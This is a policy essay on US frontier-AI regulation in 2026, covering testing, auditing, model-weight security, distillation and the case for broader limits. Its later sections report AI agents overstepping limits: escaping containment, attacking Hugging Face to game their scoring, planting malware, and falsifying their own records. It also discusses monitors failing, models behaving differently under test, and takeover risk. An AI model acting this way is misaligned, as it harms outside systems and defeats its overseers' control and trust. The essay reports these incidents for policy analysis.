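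The September accord adds promises about how companies organise themselves. Basu describes a one-page text that mentions possible future laws and calls for "four layers of controls and auditing": an internal team to monitor safety, an external auditor, technical safety controls and oversight by an independent board committee. Amodei signed it and called it only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

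The accord had no dates until the companies met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), each company agreed to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timeline for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to hold a board committee meeting.

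Checking whether a company has hired an auditor by New Year will be easy, but judging whether the auditor is competent will be much harder. The accord also sets no date by which an audit must end. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, notes that a company faces no penalty for missing a deadline. The dates still make the promises more useful than they were in September, because journalists and legislators can now point to a specific missed deadline.

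### Testing before release

Anthropic and OpenAI both proposed mandatory testing in June 2026, and they disagreed about what should follow a bad result.

Amodei compares frontier models to aircraft, which can't carry passengers until a regulator has certified them. Under Anthropic's proposal, a qualified third party would test every model above a compute threshold in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three risks. The government could block or reverse the release of a model with unacceptable risks in these areas. Amodei wants safeguards against favouritism and arbitrary decisions, because officials could misuse this power. Developers would also have to protect their model weights and report serious incidents promptly.

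OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that CAISI, the federal testing centre, evaluate the most capable models before public release and recommend changes. CAISI could not stop a release. The developer would make that decision, publish the findings and explain its response. An independent auditor would check each large developer's compliance every year. Certified assessors would periodically examine what pre-release tests could miss, including powerful models in internal use and progress towards self-improving AI.

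OpenAI also wants a legal deadline for each evaluation. If CAISI missed the deadline because it lacked staff or equipment, the developer could release the model without penalty. The deadline protects companies from a slow regulator, but Congress could effectively cancel the requirement by underfunding CAISI.

Publishing a bad result puts some pressure on a developer. Customers may leave, and a court may later ask why the company ignored a warning. OpenAI says liability rules should not give companies blanket protection. But the pressure is weakest for the most serious risks, because a company might expect large profits from a model with a small chance of causing a catastrophe, and no court could make it pay for the worst outcomes.

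A leaked draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress by October was more cautious than Amodei's essay. It would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Hashim argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026) that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder than it is now to stop a dangerous release. Stanciuc reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) that Anthropic had promised to revise the draft.

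Anthropic's draft sets a high threshold for blocking, but the July FRONTIER bill's was higher still, because it used the same figures and also required the danger to be imminent. The bill's emergency orders reached further, however, because the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model's development and internal use as well as its release. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, renewable only on fresh findings. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million a day for each violation, and doing so wilfully would be a crime.

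Both texts differ from the aviation model in who bears the burden of proof. An aircraft maker must show that its design is safe before anyone flies in it. Under the July bill, the Secretary would have to justify an order at a hearing, so a developer could release a model whose dangers nobody understood. Requiring approval first would instead hold a model back until its developer had shown it was safe. This is safer if tests often miss dangers, but more burdensome if most models are harmless.

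To verify compliance with a testing rule, a regulator has to know that the model on the market is the one the assessor tested. Developers update models often, and a small change can remove a safeguard. A secure record that identifies the exact weights would show whether they have changed. The regulator would still have to decide which changes require a new test, and both OpenAI's blueprint and the July FRONTIER bill leave that to later rules. Assessors also need access to the model without its safeguards, to find out what a thief or a determined user could do with it. Even then, passing a test is weaker evidence of safety for a model than for an aircraft, because a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

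### The bills in Congress

None of the federal bills is close to becoming law. The original FRONTIER Act went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 23 July (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Senate negotiators were then working on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

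Trahan published a summary of her revised FRONTIER Act on 19 November. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who led the original with her, has not formally joined the new version. By 4 December the MONITOR Act and the draft of the SAFE AI Act had also appeared. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and bills that haven't passed by then will have to start again. Democrats will control the next Congress, which improves the prospects of stronger bills, but the president can still veto them.

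The table compares the three bills, as Hashim and colleagues describe them, with the two companies' June proposals.

| Proposal | Who tests | What can stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint | CAISI before release, certified private assessors periodically | Nothing, since the developer decides |
| Anthropic's proposal | A government agency, or private assessors that the government authorises | A government decision that the risk in one of four areas is unacceptable |
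| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | A government order against a dangerous model, though with no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Lack of the required approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Failure to meet federal standards, or a decision by the Commerce Secretary that the model is too dangerous |

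Of the three bills, only the SAFE AI Act would have the government test models itself. It would do so before internal use as well as before release. The Act would also make developers liable when their models harm third parties through actions nobody intended. The Secretary's emergency powers to halt a model would take effect almost immediately, well before the rest of the Act.

The three bills also leave stronger state laws in place. The July FRONTIER bill would have barred states from adding their own duties on transparency, auditing and incident reporting, and its summary named SB 53 and the RAISE Act as targets. The June discussion draft had a three-year bar, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. OpenAI wants one national framework in place of state laws on the same risks, so that developers have a single set of rules to follow. But states could then no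 longer correct a federal rule that turned out to be too weak. Such a mistake is likely with a technology this new, and a handful of very large companies can afford to comply with more than one law.

### Who should do the checking

Amodei would accept either a government agency or private assessors that the government authorises and inspects. He calls the second a "regulatory markets" approach, because assessors would compete to apply public standards. Private organisations can usually pay more than an agency and hire faster. They can also specialise, and a developer could turn to another assessor if the first had a backlog.

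Private assessors have a conflict of interest when the developers they assess also pay them. Under Anthropic's leaked draft, developers could pay their assessors as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. Such a rule stops a developer from buying a particular verdict, but assessors known for leniency would still win more business. They would have less reason to be lenient if the regulator assigned them to developers and paid them from a common levy.

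Under the July FRONTIER bill, a federal official would license the assessors. They could see a very large developer's unredacted records at any time and would have to report an imminent catastrophic risk within 72 hours. Congress's audit office would report each year on whether the assessors were still independent of the industry. Someone would also have to repeat a sample of the assessors' tests to verify that they did their job.

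The official in charge would need staff to do any of this. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the bill established the post in a single line among its definitions, yet gave its holder 180 days to issue all the required rules. The industry complained instead that oversight would be too heavy. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes a critic of the June draft's "aggressive auditing regime".

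A government agency does not depend on developers for income, and it can use knowledge that private assessors lack. A tester has to know which steps in building a biological weapon are difficult to judge whether a model gives real help with them, and much of that information is secret. OpenAI makes this case for CAISI and says the centre would need permanent legal status, competitive pay, access to classified computers and help from the security agencies.

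IFP, a think tank, recommends a budget of at least $84 million a year for CAISI. Among the companies CAISI would inspect, a developer that barely qualified as very large under the July FRONTIER bill would spend an average of $3.3 billion a year on AI, about 40 times that budget.

An agency can lose its independence to politicians as well as to industry. Officials at the testing centre, which the administration now calls the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). To check such an agency's work, Congress or a court would need to see its test results and reasons, which is difficult when the thresholds are classified.

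Regulators could also direct rules at the company rather than the model. They would then examine how a developer makes decisions, including who can delay a release, how it handles warnings from safety staff, and how it supervises models it uses only internally. The July FRONTIER bill partly took this approach. Its assessors would have continuously examined a very large developer's governance and risk monitoring, whether or not a release was near. The internal teams and board committees in the White House accord are also company-level measures, but they are not legally binding.

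Company-level rules suit a period when developers update models constantly and use their strongest models internally before releasing them. They also cover failures that model tests can't detect, such as executives ignoring a warning. To verify compliance, inspectors have to read internal messages, interview staff and compare the company's decisions with its own procedures. A company with good paperwork can pass such an inspection and still build a dangerous model, so these rules can't replace model tests.

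A sensible division of labour would have government specialists test for risks that involve secret knowledge, which they can see, and licensed assessors handle routine tests and company inspections. The SAFE AI Act's embedded evaluators could do both if the government could recruit enough of them. OpenAI's phased plan would not require evaluations before release until an agency is fully staffed, and that delay is risky when models improve within months.

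### What a common floor does to the race

A binding minimum standard changes what a developer can gain by cutting corners, as the model by Armstrong and colleagues illustrates. In its five-team example, each team chooses a safety level of 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%.

Suppose a rule now forbids any safety level below 0.6. Every team would still prefer to take fewer precautions, so all five settle at 0.6, and the chance of disaster falls to 40%. Each team wins as often as it did before, because the precautions slow them all down equally. A developer can therefore support such a floor without giving up its position in the race.

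If the floor of 0.6 is only a promise, it does not hold. A team that secretly drops to 0.4 while the others keep to 0.6 doubles its chance of winning from 20% to 40%. Its expected payoff, which is the chance of winning multiplied by the chance that its AI is safe, rises from 0.12 to 0.16. The White House accord has this weakness wherever outsiders can't see what a company does. Public commitments with dates are somewhat more reliable, because a company that visibly breaks one risks its reputation and makes legislation more likely.

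In the model, safety is a single number that a regulator can measure. Real standards cover only some precautions, so developers can still save time by neglecting those that aren't tested. A company that must test for cyberattacks and biological weapons might put less effort into problems that are harder to measure, such as whether a model conceals its aims. A minimum standard therefore works best when regulators can add new tests quickly. Rules on a company's general conduct also help because they don't depend on a list of known dangers.

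Minimum standards, whether binding or voluntary, do not limit the speed of development. A developer can train its next model while assessors examine the last one, and Gan's results suggest that audits alone would not slow the race. An approval requirement would delay sales, but OpenAI's blueprint and similar plans include a fixed time limit intended to keep that delay short. A developer that could use an unapproved model for its own research would lose little of its lead.

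American minimum standards would affect foreign rivals only partly. The July FRONTIER bill applied to any developer operating in interstate or foreign commerce, which could include a Chinese company that sells in the United States. But the government would have little power over a foreign developer that put its weights online for anyone to download. As a partial remedy, OpenAI suggests that federal agencies refuse to use frontier systems, or buy products that rely on them, unless the systems have undergone a recognised evaluation. The value of government contracts would give foreign developers some reason to submit to testing, but private businesses could still use untested models.

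### Effects on market concentration

Testing and audits have fixed costs, which large companies can bear more easily. Setting requirements by developer size reduces this problem. Under the July FRONTIER bill, only a very large developer would have to keep an independent assessor permanently, and a small company that used someone else's model without substantially modifying it would have no obligations as a frontier developer. Representative Scott Franklin, a Republican sponsor, defended the bill by telling Ripon Advance that not every developer needs the same regulation.

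Fines can undo some of the relief. The July bill allowed penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, or $365 million for a single violation that lasts a year. That is about a ninth of what a developer at the bottom of the very large tier would spend on AI in a year. But it is about seven times what a developer at the bottom of the large tier might have earned over three years, which could be only $50 million. Fines proportional to turnover, like the EU's, treat companies of different sizes more evenly.

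Confidential rules are harder to justify than costs. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported that smaller developers were unhappy that the framework the White House had discussed with the industry's major players was secret. A company that doesn't know the threshold can't tell whether its next model will cross it, or plan its spending and release date around a test. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed list of the dangerous abilities the government tests for could help an attacker. But the government could publish the procedure, the timetable and a developer's right to object without revealing the tests.

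Companies benefit from early contact with the government because those that help design a test learn what will satisfy the testers and can build their products accordingly. The framework also provides for "trusted partners". If a government lets selected firms use powerful models before everyone else, those firms can repair their software or develop new services weeks ahead of competitors. Open criteria for becoming a partner and a public list of the firms that have met them would each limit this advantage.

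The largest developers also help write the rules. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, notes that OpenAI published its blueprint in the same week its chief executive, Sam Altman, met congressional leaders. The bipartisan June draft appeared at about the same time. Anthropic circulated bill text, and the six signatories of the White House accord agreed on their own deadlines with the task force. Their involvement is partly unavoidable, because few people outside these companies know how frontier models work.

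Showing that the rules serve the companies is also not enough to prove capture. Both June proposals would impose real duties on the firms that wrote them, and Anthropic's would let the government stop its products. The risk of capture is greatest in details that few voters notice, such as who chooses the assessor, how imminent a danger must be before officials can act, and which state laws would be overridden. Anthropic's draft became public only through a leak, and the company promised a revision after only days of criticism.

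## Security requirements for model weights

Even if a developer passes every safety test, someone can still steal its model, remove the safeguards, and use it without being audited. Governments can set security requirements to prevent this, usually as one clause of a broader safety bill. These requirements affect racing and the concentration of power in ways that testing rules don't.

### What developers have to protect

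*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) draws on interviews with more than 30 security and AI experts about how to keep weights from being copied. Weights are the most valuable target because they are the product of all the spending on data, research and computing. Training Google's Gemini Ultra reportedly cost nearly $200 million, but someone who stole a model of that generation could have run it for less than half a cent per thousand tokens (words or parts of words).

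A developer's training methods and unfinished research are also worth stealing. From 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, according to *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). Stolen weights are useful immediately but become outdated, while a stolen method can improve every model the thief builds later, but only if the thief has the chips and engineers to use it.

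Methods are also harder to guard than weights. Weights take up terabytes, and a developer can keep them on a few servers. A method may be simple enough to explain in a short conversation, and traces of it are scattered across code, documents and messages. The experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues worried more about people, including employees who reveal something by accident, than about hacking.

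### RAND's five security levels

RAND defines each security level by the kind of attack it should withstand. The table gives the approximate upper limit on each attacker's resources and some of the measures required. Each level also includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker | Resources for one operation | Examples of what the level requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | Multifactor login, records of who used sensitive systems |
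| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, $10,000 | Weights stored only on servers, outside security reviews |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying hard |
| 4 | Leading state hackers in a standard operation | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, encryption of weights while in use |
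| 5 | The most capable states in a top-priority operation | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion | Isolation from all outside networks except to serve customers, supervision of everyone with access |

Insiders are in the third group even though they have little money, because they already have access. The strongest states can run more than 100 standard operations a year, so a developer at level 3 is exposed to attacks that are routine for those states. The budgets overstate the cost of an attack for a state that has already paid for its hacking tools.

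The limit on outgoing data relies on the weights being large. At one megabyte per second, for example, a thief would need more than 11 days to extract one terabyte, which gives the security team time to notice. Some of RAND's experts thought such limits would be very useful and cost little, while others thought they would fail and interfere with legitimate work.

Level 5 requires protection equivalent to that for Top Secret information. In 2024, RAND judged that nobody could yet achieve this and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) lists 43 controls meant to achieve Level 5 by 2028 or 2029. It concentrates on buildings, hardware and staff, which take years to prepare.

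The highest security levels for training methods would affect employees' private lives. At level 4, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include strict rules on foreign travel, a duty to report relationships, and reviews of what staff publish. At level 5, staff would need a security clearance or equivalent vetting and could not work on the protected methods remotely. Some might live on site, and nobody could work in more than one of the most sensitive research compartments.

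Experts agree much less about the upper levels than the lower ones. Some told RAND that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to a few dozen at most, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical. Some believed level 3 measures would stop any attacker, and others that no system would seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. A law that required level 5 would therefore impose large costs for a benefit that experts can't yet measure.

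### Where developers stand

OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below level 3, according to two people familiar with security reviews that the *Financial Times* reported on in December 2026 (summarised in Faisal 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). *Closing the AI Security Gap* likewise puts frontier companies at roughly level 3. These companies can probably keep out criminals, but they can't count on keeping out the Chinese state.

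Harjas (2026), in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, recounts that the security startup Hacktron took over two OpenAI employee accounts in July, and concludes that a state could easily steal the company's secrets. This is plausible for training methods and internal research, since employees' accounts often give access to both. The break-in is weaker evidence that a state could steal model weights, which a developer can guard separately.

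Companies have reasons to protect their property, but Nevo argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that market forces won't be enough. A company pays for all of its added security, while much of the harm falls on the public if a thief misuses the model. Strict security also slows research, so a company that adopts it alone may fall behind. A separate RAND study of the government's role lists competitive pressure among the problems with voluntary security commitments.

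A binding requirement would solve part of this problem, as the common safety floor does in Armstrong and colleagues' model. But American developers could still lose ground to Chinese developers.

### How security affects racing

Suppose a leading developer is six months ahead and wants to spend three months testing a dangerous new model. If the weights are secure, it will still be three months ahead when it finishes. If a rival steals the weights on the day training ends, the rival can use the model and build on it while the leader is still testing, so the lead no longer gives the leader time for caution. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Hadshar and Davidson, Forethought, 2024) therefore treats the risk of theft as reducing the lead.

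*How to pace the US frontier* (AI Futures Project, August 2026) estimates that the United States leads China by about 4–8 months, and that China would take about a year to catch up if American development halted. Catching up would take longer than the current lead because much of China's progress comes from American models and methods, and a halt would cut off the supply of new ones. These figures are the group's judgements rather than measurements, and a theft of the best weights at the start of the halt would erase the lead at once.

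The group also suggests that the United States could end up with a larger lead if it paused and rapidly improved security than if it raced ahead. If a developer raced to build superhuman AI, China might steal it almost immediately, whereas a developer that paused would build it later but might be able to protect it. However, this only works if security improves faster than China catches up. The pause could last about a year, but the facilities for level 5 take several years to build, so developers would have to start preparing well before the pause.

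Strong security for model weights preserves a developer's lead but doesn't determine how the developer uses it. The developer could slow down for safety, though only a separate rule would require it to. It could also speed up, since in Gan's model developers race largely for the prize of finishing first, and that prize is worth more if nobody can steal it.

Security also directly slows research. If it slowed a leader's research by a quarter, the leader would make nine months' progress in a year and lose three months of its lead to a rival moving at full speed. But security would also slow a rival that relies on leaked research, so the leader would lose less of its lead, or might even extend it.

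A state that can no longer steal a model easily may try harder, for example by raising the theft from a standard operation to a top-priority one, or by bribing and threatening employees. RAND's list of ways to steal weights also includes armed break-ins and military takeover. Strong security is still worthwhile if it leaves only a few states able to attempt a theft, but those states might cause more damage in the attempt.

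Finally, spies who can no longer read a developer's messages can't tell their government how far ahead that developer is. The government may then assume the lead is large and speed up its own AI development. Secrecy also makes mutual restraint harder, because neither country can see whether the other has sped up. Fudenberg and Koh found the same problem between companies. AI Futures Project expects that, to check an agreement, the United States and China would each need more access to the other's developers than American regulators would need at home. Security rules that didn't allow such inspections could therefore obstruct a deal to slow down.

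### Copying a model without stealing it

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. It is a standard research technique, but developers forbid customers from using it to build competing models. A company doesn't need a model's weights to distil it. It can ask the model large numbers of questions, as any customer could, and train its own model to give similar answers.

In a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026), three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. They describe millions of exchanges with Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The companies bought subscriptions in bulk and used resellers that hid the buyers' identities and locations. When a developer blocked one route, the companies'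 software switched to another.

The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' strategy and say that it greatly shortened development. They infer its importance from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which is weaker evidence than a measurement of how much each model learned this way. Some details are also inconsistent. For example, the agencies list GPT-5 among the sources for DeepSeek's R1 and V3 models, but R1 came out in early 2025 and OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until that August.

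RAND's levels include a few defences against distillation, such as limits on queries per account, but a company with thousands of accounts can get around these. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend watching for unusual patterns of use, sharing that information between companies, and subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. Altered answers would also harm honest customers whom the developer wrongly suspected. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, adds that a distiller can buy records of other people's conversations with a model, which is even harder to stop. China has threatened countermeasures if the United States tries to constrain Chinese models.

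Competitors can't distill a model until they can query it, and their imitation usually falls short of the original, so distillation shortens a lead without eliminating it. If they steal the weights, they can catch up immediately, even if the developer has never released the model. If developers keep their strongest models for internal research, they will lose less to distillation, and the security of their weights will matter more.

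### Whether strong security requires a single project

If developers need the government's help to withstand attacks by other states, one option is to merge them into a single government project. Forethought gives two security arguments for this. One project would have fewer systems for attackers to break into, and it would have more money than any single company and access to the government's best security.

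The first argument is stronger when several developers have similar models, because a thief needs to steal from only one of them. If three developers each have an independent 10% chance of losing their weights, the chance that at least one does is about 27%. A single project with the same defences would have a 10% chance, if attackers tried no harder.

But attackers would probably try harder to steal from a single project. Hadshar and Davidson expect more serious attacks, and perhaps earlier ones, before the project's defences were ready. In the example, merging would make theft more likely if this extra effort raised the single project's risk above 27%. A very large project might also have more staff and buildings to protect than the separate companies did. Hadshar and Davidson find it unclear whether merging would make theft by China less likely. They are more confident that it would keep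 models from weaker attackers, who couldn't overcome the stronger defences however much they wanted the weights.

The government could also help several companies at once by vetting their staff, warning them about specific threats, testing their defences and requiring them all to meet the same security standard. Forethought thinks companies would have strong financial reasons to meet even a very high standard if their business depended on it, and that new security technology could lower the cost. It sees no reason in principle why the government couldn't secure several projects, but acknowledges that its authors are not security experts.

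RAND's work suggests that securing model weights doesn't require government ownership, since its highest security level calls for government help instead. Ownership doesn't guarantee security either, as RAND notes that several American intelligence agencies have suffered severe breaches. The best argument for merging developers into one project is that there may be too few cleared engineers and secure buildings for three or four companies, in which case a single project could be ready sooner. Until someone shows that such a shortage exists, security alone is a weak reason to give up independent developers.

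### Who can see what developers build

Measures that keep secrets from foreign spies also keep them from legislators, journalists and rival scientists. When a developer divides research into compartments, no employee can steal everything, but hardly anyone below the leadership can see what the whole project is for. If staff need clearances, whoever grants them can remove a critic from the work. Publication reviews can block warnings as easily as leaks.

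Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include whistleblower protection from level 2 upwards, so staff can still raise concerns under strong security. For a closed government project, Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a channel that would have to resolve technical staff's safety concerns, not just record them. A representative could argue an employee's case without identifying the employee. She also suggests protecting people who reasonably believe that a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely, which is easier to show than the "substantial and specific danger" the law now requires.

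Protecting weights restricts oversight less than protecting methods does. An inspector can question and test a model through an interface that prevents copying, so a developer can guard the weights closely and still let outsiders learn what the model can do. Methods can leak through conversation, so protecting them means limiting who talks to whom. A developer could apply level 4 to its weights and only level 2 to its methods, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider reasonable if the weights are at greater risk. Foreign rivals would then learn more about how to build such models, but scientists outside the company could still scrutinise its research.

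Weight security also affects who can compete. A developer can't both guard a model's weights and publish them, so a strict requirement would end open-weight releases of the models it covered. Smaller companies would find it hard to pay for level 4 or 5 security, and those that built on open models would depend more on the few developers that could afford it.

Government help with security also gives the government influence over developers. Officials who vet staff and inspect systems learn what a company is building before the public does, and a developer may hesitate to oppose an agency whose approval it needs. RAND warns that weights are much harder to protect in countries whose intelligence services have a history of operating against domestic targets. A requirement designed only to stop foreign thieves would not address that risk, so any agency that gains access to developers' systems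 needs oversight from Congress or the courts.

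## The argument that targeted measures are not enough

A developer can pass every test, hire a good auditor and guard its weights closely while still building more capable AI as fast as it can. Some critics conclude that targeted measures can't contain the gravest risk, which is losing control of AI far more capable than people. Their argument has five premises:

1. The risk grows with the speed of capability gains, because faster gains leave less time to learn how to control each new system.
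2. Targeted measures leave that speed to the developers.
3. A dangerous model can do harm inside the developer, before any release.
4. Tests cannot yet show that a very capable model is safe.
5. Some failures are permanent, so nobody could correct the rules afterwards.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, hold a strong version of this view. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with extinction risk from AI. They point out that training sets billions of weights automatically, and that nobody can tell from the weights why a model made a choice or how it would act in an unfamiliar situation. They reject licensing as a solution because regulators don't know how to align advanced AI with human values any better than developers do.

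### The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face

Most of the new evidence comes from the summer of 2026. In July, OpenAI tested the hacking ability of tens of thousands of AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves). *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what went wrong. The investigators, from METR and the safety group Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent each other.

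OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate, and about 700 of those joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had been given tasks that were unintentionally impossible, so they looked for ways to fool the automatic scoring. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, even though they recognised that this was outside their assignment. They spent much of their effort trying to defeat a check that, as far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never put in place.

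Some agents also falsified parts of their own records. The investigators found this in about 7% of the records they evaluated, always on a small scale. In a summary under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) adds that the agents rarely seemed to want to deceive people.

OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered and could remove confidential details, though the investigators say they noted every important removal. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. There was too much material for three people to read, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They did not examine whether OpenAI's safeguards worked or whether its planned repairs would be adequate.

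OpenAI's own technical report describes several missed warnings. Agents began leaving each other messages in May, and late that month an internal team noticed some of this activity, along with forbidden internet access. On 27 June a security alert led staff to the test, but the staff on call advised that stopping it was unnecessary. On 5 July OpenAI shut down a service that agents had taken over, and resumed testing two days later. The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, but OpenAI did not detect suspicious activity until 19 July. By then Hugging Face had stopped the intrusion on its own, according to the public broadcaster KQED.

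### Claude's intrusions into real systems

Anthropic assessed four similar incidents in September. It had first searched about 141,000 records of tests in which its Claude models might have reached the internet, and found three intrusions into outside systems. That search missed some relevant records, including those of a fourth intrusion from January. Anthropic then scanned 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

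All four incidents happened in hacking exercises that one outside partner had built. According to its instructions, Claude had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left it connected. In the incident that worries Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 put malicious software in a public repository, from which 15 outside systems installed it, and then got into a security company's database. The model's output repeatedly described the situation as a simulation, despite strong evidence to the contrary.

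In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures because Claude appeared to believe the targets were simulated. It later withdrew that explanation. When researchers reran the Mythos 5 case from various points with clearer evidence that the internet was real, the model still attacked, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to reckless pursuit of the task and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that let it continue.

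Anthropic found no coordination between agents, no attempt to hide evidence and no goal beyond the exercise. Anthropic was assessing its own products, but it published the full Mythos 5 record and agreed to give METR wide access for an independent investigation.

### Harm before release

These incidents are strong evidence that harm can begin inside a developer. A research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release carried out most of the Hugging Face attack, so a rule that applied only at release would not have covered it. According to Greenblatt, the other model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was responsible for roughly 5% of the activity.

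But a targeted rule can also apply before release, as in the SAFE AI Act and the July FRONTIER bill. A narrower rule might have been enough in July. If the law had required OpenAI to stop a test once agents escaped from it and to get outside approval before resuming, the evaluation could not have restarted on 7 July without that approval.

Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended, which again suggests a narrow remedy. OpenAI's case is harder, because its agents broke through the barriers the company had set up. The investigators doubt that better security alone will prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026).

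Mandatory testing could add to this danger. All the incidents above happened during tests of models without their usual safeguards. Government testers have had an incident too. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute reported in August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet, which the testers had deliberately let it use. Any law that requires dangerous-capability tests should therefore set standards for where and how testers run them.

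### What tests can and cannot show

Anthropic admits that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misbehaviour this serious. It had never tried an exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. When it built one, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, about 30% of the time.

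Even those results are hard to interpret. In a replica of the Mythos 5 incident, the newer models did harm only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so the test can't show whether they would avoid doing harm in a real system. More realistic tests would help, but a capable model may also get better at recognizing them.

Monitoring a model while it works is a partial substitute. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably catch the behaviour in these incidents. However, another new monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning repeatedly described the situation as a simulation, which led the monitor to the same conclusion. OpenAI says the safeguards on its public products would have detected the Hugging Face attack. Both companies tested their defences against attacks they already knew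 about, which are easier to catch than new kinds.

The incidents don't show how often models misbehave in ordinary use, because the agents had been told to hack something and lacked the safeguards that customers' models have. Four incidents in 481 million records isn't a meaningful rate either, since only 9.2 million records showed possible signs of internet access. Tests can reveal that a model is dangerous, as Anthropic's new ones did. The premise that tests can't establish safety is well supported, but it is as much a reason for stricter limits on how developers use a model as for slowing the whole industry.

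### Speed and permanence

In Gan's model, audits reduce risk without slowing the race, which supports the premise that targeted measures do not affect its speed. That premise holds less well for a licence that a regulator can withhold or for security rules that slow research.

It is harder to establish whether speed itself creates the danger. California's suit against OpenAI cites the company's own research, published in November, which found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Anthropic also reports that monitoring gets harder. Yet its newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in the tests above, so greater capability does not always mean worse behaviour. The risk depends on how far capabilities get ahead of people's ability to control them. A slowdown lowers the risk only if that ability improves in the meantime, as in Gan's model.

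None of the 2026 incidents did permanent damage. Hugging Face recovered, and the companies changed their tests and monitoring. Scher and colleagues think humanity could probably survive even wars or terrorist attacks that involve AI. But they think superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task, could permanently take power from people and probably cause their extinction. That forecast can't be tested against past events.

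In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the METR and Redwood investigators, writing personally, considers the attack a major warning shot but fears it may be the last. A more capable group of agents might hide its activity better, so the next visible failure could be much worse.

### California's suit as a test of liability

Courts can punish a developer even where no AI rule covers its conduct. On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" on the grounds that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

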